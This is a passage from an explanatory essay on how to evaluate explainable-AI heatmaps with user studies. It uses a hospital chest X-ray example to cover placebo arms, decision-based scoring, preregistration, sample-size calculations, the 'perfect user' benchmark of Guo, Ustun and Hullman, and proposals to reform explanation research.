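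In a second review, *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman looked at more than 200 user studies and found that most had sampled only Western populations but drew conclusions about people in general. They cite psychological research in which people from individualist and collectivist countries explained things differently. Few researchers have checked whether this difference affects how people read a heatmap, so its effect is unknown. Most of the 30 or more literature reviews that Peters and Carman examined did not mention the problem either.

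### A study of a heatmap tool, step by step

Suppose a hospital has a model that checks chest X-rays for a collapsed lung, and the supplier offers to add heatmaps. The hospital wants to know whether to switch them on.

The study should start from the decision the heatmaps are meant to improve. At night, an emergency doctor looks at the X-ray and the model's output and decides whether to call in a radiologist or leave the image until morning. A panel of radiologists who have seen each patient's later scans can determine which decision was right.

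The participants should be emergency doctors, because they make this decision. Radiologists might read the heatmaps better than these doctors, and students worse. The researchers should ask participants about their experience with AI and name the group they studied in their conclusion, for instance "emergency doctors at nine Irish hospitals".

If the model is right 90% of the time, it would misread only about four of 40 randomly chosen X-rays, too few to show whether doctors catch its errors. The researchers could instead use 28 X-rays that the model read correctly and 12 that it misread, including both missed collapses and false alarms. They should draw each group at random from the model's real outputs, so that they cannot pick errors that the heatmaps happen to expose. However, doctors may notice the unusual number of errors and become warier than they are at work.

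The researchers then assign each doctor at random to one of four groups, or arms:

| Arm | What the doctor sees |
|---|---|
| 1 | X-ray alone |
| 2 | X-ray and prediction |
| 3 | X-ray, prediction and real heatmap |
| 4 | X-ray, prediction and placebo heatmap |

For the placebo, they can use the heatmap of a different patient for whom the model made the same prediction. It has the right colours and falls on believable parts of the chest, but it doesn't show how the model processed this X-ray. If arm 3 does better than arm 2, adding heatmaps helped. If it also does better than arm 4, the content of the heatmaps mattered, not just the presence of a coloured picture. Kolter (2020) and co-authors included such a placebo in an early large experiment and found that feature attributions helped people only slightly and sometimes led to worse decisions.

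The main outcome should be what the doctors decide, not how much they say they trust the model. One suitable measure is

score = (share of right predictions followed + share of wrong predictions rejected) / 2.

A doctor who always follows the model scores 50%, and so does one who follows it at random, no matter how often. Suppose doctors in arm 2 follow 90% of the model's right predictions and reject 50% of its wrong ones, while doctors in arm 3 follow 95% and reject 40%. The score falls from 70% in arm 2 to 67.5% in arm 3. But the model is right 90% of the time in normal use, so the doctors' accuracy there would rise from 86% to 89.5%. The hospital should report both figures, because together they show that the heatmaps made doctors more accurate only by making them agree with the model more often.

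Before the first doctor takes part, the researchers should preregister the study, which means publishing their hypotheses, main outcome, number of participants, rules for excluding people and planned analysis. This stops them from measuring many outcomes and reporting only the ones that turned out well. If heatmaps had no effect and the researchers tested 12 unrelated outcomes, they would have a 46% chance of at least one "significant" result.

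### How many doctors

Baer and colleagues, who preregistered their experiment, show how to choose the number of participants. They planned for 50 people per arm, a standard deviation of 17.3 percentage points between people's scores, a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in only one direction, the calculation is approximately

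smallest detectable difference = 2.49 × standard deviation × √(2 / people per arm).

With their figures, this is 2.49 × 17.3 × √(2/50) = 8.6 points. A one-tailed test would also suit the hospital, because the hospital would leave the heatmaps off whether they were useless or harmful.

If the hospital thinks a gain of 5 points would be worth having, 50 doctors per arm are not enough. Solving the equation for 5 points gives about 150 per arm. Detecting half the difference takes four times as many people.

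The standard deviation has to be guessed in advance, and if the guess is too low, the study will recruit too few people. Baer and colleagues assumed that people's accuracy would spread evenly between 35% and 95%, and thought this was cautious. But people's results were so divided that the standard deviation was 23.7 points in the group with fully faithful heatmaps and 17.9 points in the group with 85% faithful heatmaps. With that much variation, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more between these two groups. The observed difference was 6.6 points, which would have taken about 125 people per arm to detect reliably. A small pilot would give the hospital a better guess.

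The hospital needs 150 doctors in each of arms 2, 3 and 4, or 450 in total, which is nearly as many as the 457 clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment. It also needs some for arm 1. It could recruit fewer doctors by having each one read one set of X-rays with heatmaps and a similar set without, because differences in skill between doctors would then partly cancel out. If a doctor's two scores correlated at 0.5, comparing arms 2 and 3 could take about 75 doctors instead of 300. However, doctors who learn from the heatmaps where to look may then do better without them, which would hide part of the benefit.

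The hospital should also decide in advance what it would conclude from finding no significant gain, which could mean that the heatmaps do nothing or that the study was too small. To distinguish these, Baer and colleagues added a second test for whether the data rule out an effect large enough to matter. A significant gain that might be 5 points or more would support switching the heatmaps on. A significant gain clearly below 5 points would be real but of little value. If there is no significant gain and the data rule out 5 points, the hospital can leave the heatmaps off with some confidence. If neither test gives a clear answer, the study needs more doctors.

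### What a perfect user could gain

Before recruiting hundreds of doctors, the hospital could calculate whether heatmaps could help much. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose doing this by imagining a perfectly rational user who knows how often each kind of case occurs and always takes the action with the best expected result. No real user with the same information can do better on average.

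Their example is a doctor who decides whether a patient needs a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, an unnecessary biopsy scores 0, and no biopsy scores 0.5. The calculation compares two averages:

possible gain = score with the best action for each patient − score with the single best action for everyone.

Suppose 40% of patients have the disease (the numbers here are invented). Giving everyone a biopsy scores 0.4 and giving nobody one scores 0.5, so the best single rule for all patients scores 0.5. Now suppose the X-rays divide patients into two equal groups, in which 70% and 10% have the disease. The perfect user orders biopsies only for the first group and scores 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6. The X-rays can therefore raise the score by at most 0.1.

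Doctors already use some of that information. If they order biopsies for half the patients, and 60% of those have the disease, they score 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55. Better use of the X-rays could add at most 0.05. If an experiment found that heatmaps raised the doctors' score by 0.02, the gain would be two-fifths of the possible improvement. Without this calculation, it might look negligible.

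In this framework, the perfect user gains nothing from the heatmap, because a program computes it from the X-ray and the prediction, and the perfect user has already extracted all the information in both. Heatmaps can help real doctors only because doctors miss some of that information. Guo and colleagues therefore advise researchers to check first that the case-by-case information matters for the decision, then that people are not already using most of it, and only then to run an experiment.

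Based on hospital records and X-rays, the estimated possible gain for the biopsy decision was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score without any information about individual patients. This leaves room for explanations to help. But the decisions attributed to doctors came from a program that applied rules to radiology reports, so the example cannot show how much real doctors miss.

They also applied the method to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and without explanations they used only about a fifth of the available information. Heatmaps raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13). Random heatmaps, which highlighted arbitrary words, raised it by 7 points (3 to 10), so much of the benefit cannot have come from information in the heatmaps. Perhaps any highlighting made people read more carefully. The calculation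 showed that people had room to improve, but a placebo was needed to measure how much of the improvement depended on the heatmaps' content.

The other was Bansal and colleagues' experiment, in which people judged whether product reviews were positive. Most of the explanations contained almost only information that people had already used, and they changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted this failure, although they made the calculation after the results were known.

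In a third example, a language model stood in for an engineer who had to find out whether another model had been trained on toxic comments. Explanations that listed the three most important features of the other model's internal activity contained nearly all the useful information, but they raised the stand-in's accuracy by only 2 points. Listing five features raised it by 4. When users leave useful information unused, training them may help more than improving the explanation.

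The method has practical limitations. No two X-rays are identical, so a simple calculation would treat each image as if it revealed its patient's condition with certainty. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar images and checking the result on new ones, so their estimate of the possible gain depends on the grouping. An emergency doctor may also know things from examining the patient that the X-ray does not show. The calculated limit will be too low unless the perfect user has that information too.

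Guo and colleagues also dispute Fok and Weld's claim that an explanation can improve decisions only if it lets people verify the AI's answer. They argue that an explanation could help by revealing that the model is unreliable, so that doctors make better use of their own knowledge. This is a sound objection to verification as a strict requirement, but it does not overturn the pattern Fok and Weld found in experiments.

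Jessica Hullman describes the proposal for a wider audience in the blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* Some readers objected that a single score can leave out things people value. One imagined a loan officer who learns from an explanation that the AI marked an applicant down because trans people have less secure jobs, and who then approves the application even though the AI rejected it. By the bank's measure, the explanation made the decision worse. Hullman agrees that explanations can be valuable when the formal description of a decision omits something important, but doubts that most vague research on explanations is motivated by such cases.

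### Proposals for reform

Pičulin and colleagues want researchers to run better user studies and rely less on computed scores, and they want the AI community to value good user studies more. Suh and colleagues make a similar demand and compare explanations to drugs, which companies have to test on patients even when the biology is convincing. They answer the objection that human participants are biased and hard to recruit by pointing out that standard AI test sets also contain people's biases and took a long time to collect, yet researchers use them.

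Moshkovitz and colleagues think the problem starts before evaluation, because researchers develop methods without defining what the explanation is for. By their count, only 11% of the conference papers formally defined a goal. They want researchers to put less effort into new methods and more into these foundations, and they offer a checklist of five requirements: a precise definition, a claim that an experiment could refute, a test of faithfulness, a concrete use, and an evaluation with users in that setting.

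Moshkovitz and colleagues respond to the objection that explainability might advance through trial and error, as deep learning did long before anyone had a theory of it. They reply that deep-learning researchers could see their progress in rising accuracy, whereas researchers on explanations have no comparable signal. This reply is strong, but it is a better argument for agreeing on outcomes to measure than for formal definitions. For example, a hospital can test whether heatmaps help its doctors without a general definition of an explanation.

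In their survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, more than three quarters said explanation methods had helped them moderately or significantly, but 44% did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and only four had run a user study. People who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer, which would inflate the share reporting a benefit.

Afroogh and colleagues want experts to certify AI systems instead of having the systems explained to users, so they would see better studies of heatmaps as improving the wrong approach. They argue that a completely faithful explanation of an opaque model would be the model itself, which would then no longer be opaque, and that any simpler explanation is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness.

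This argument applies to explanations presented as reproducing how a model works, but not to those presented as something narrower. "You would have got the loan with €3,000 less debt" can be entirely true of the bank's model without describing the rest of it. Certification also would not tell an applicant why the bank refused her. Afroogh and colleagues limit their criticism to explanations added to opaque models to win users' trust. They accept that engineers can use the same tools for debugging, and they do not criticise models that people can read directly.

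The remaining proposal is to use computed scores as a first filter. Sokol and Vogt complain that researchers adopted user studies without clear guidelines and reuse questionable designs, which makes the findings hard to compare. Chen and Talwalkar, who ran such studies, stress how long they take. If a hospital had to choose among ten heatmap methods, testing each on a separate group of 150 doctors would take 1,500 doctors, plus those in the comparison groups. If computed scores first narrowed the choice to two methods, 300 would be enough.

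The saving is worthwhile only if the program's score predicts usefulness. If the two are unrelated, keeping two methods out of ten gives only a 20% chance of keeping the best one. Experiments so far give little reason to think that small differences in faithfulness scores predict how useful heatmaps are. The hospital could more safely use a program to discard methods with serious defects, such as producing the same heatmap when the model's weights are random.

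Simulated users are another possible filter. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) describes a system that accurately predicted which explanations people would prefer in three tasks. But people often prefer explanations that do not help them make good decisions, so a hospital would need a simulation that predicts doctors' decisions.

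Moshkovitz and colleagues propose that researchers treat the usefulness of every computed score as a hypothesis and test it for each task. The hospital could run its study with several heatmap methods, see which score best predicts the doctors' decisions, and use that score to screen later methods for reading chest X-rays. It would have to check the score again before using it for another decision.
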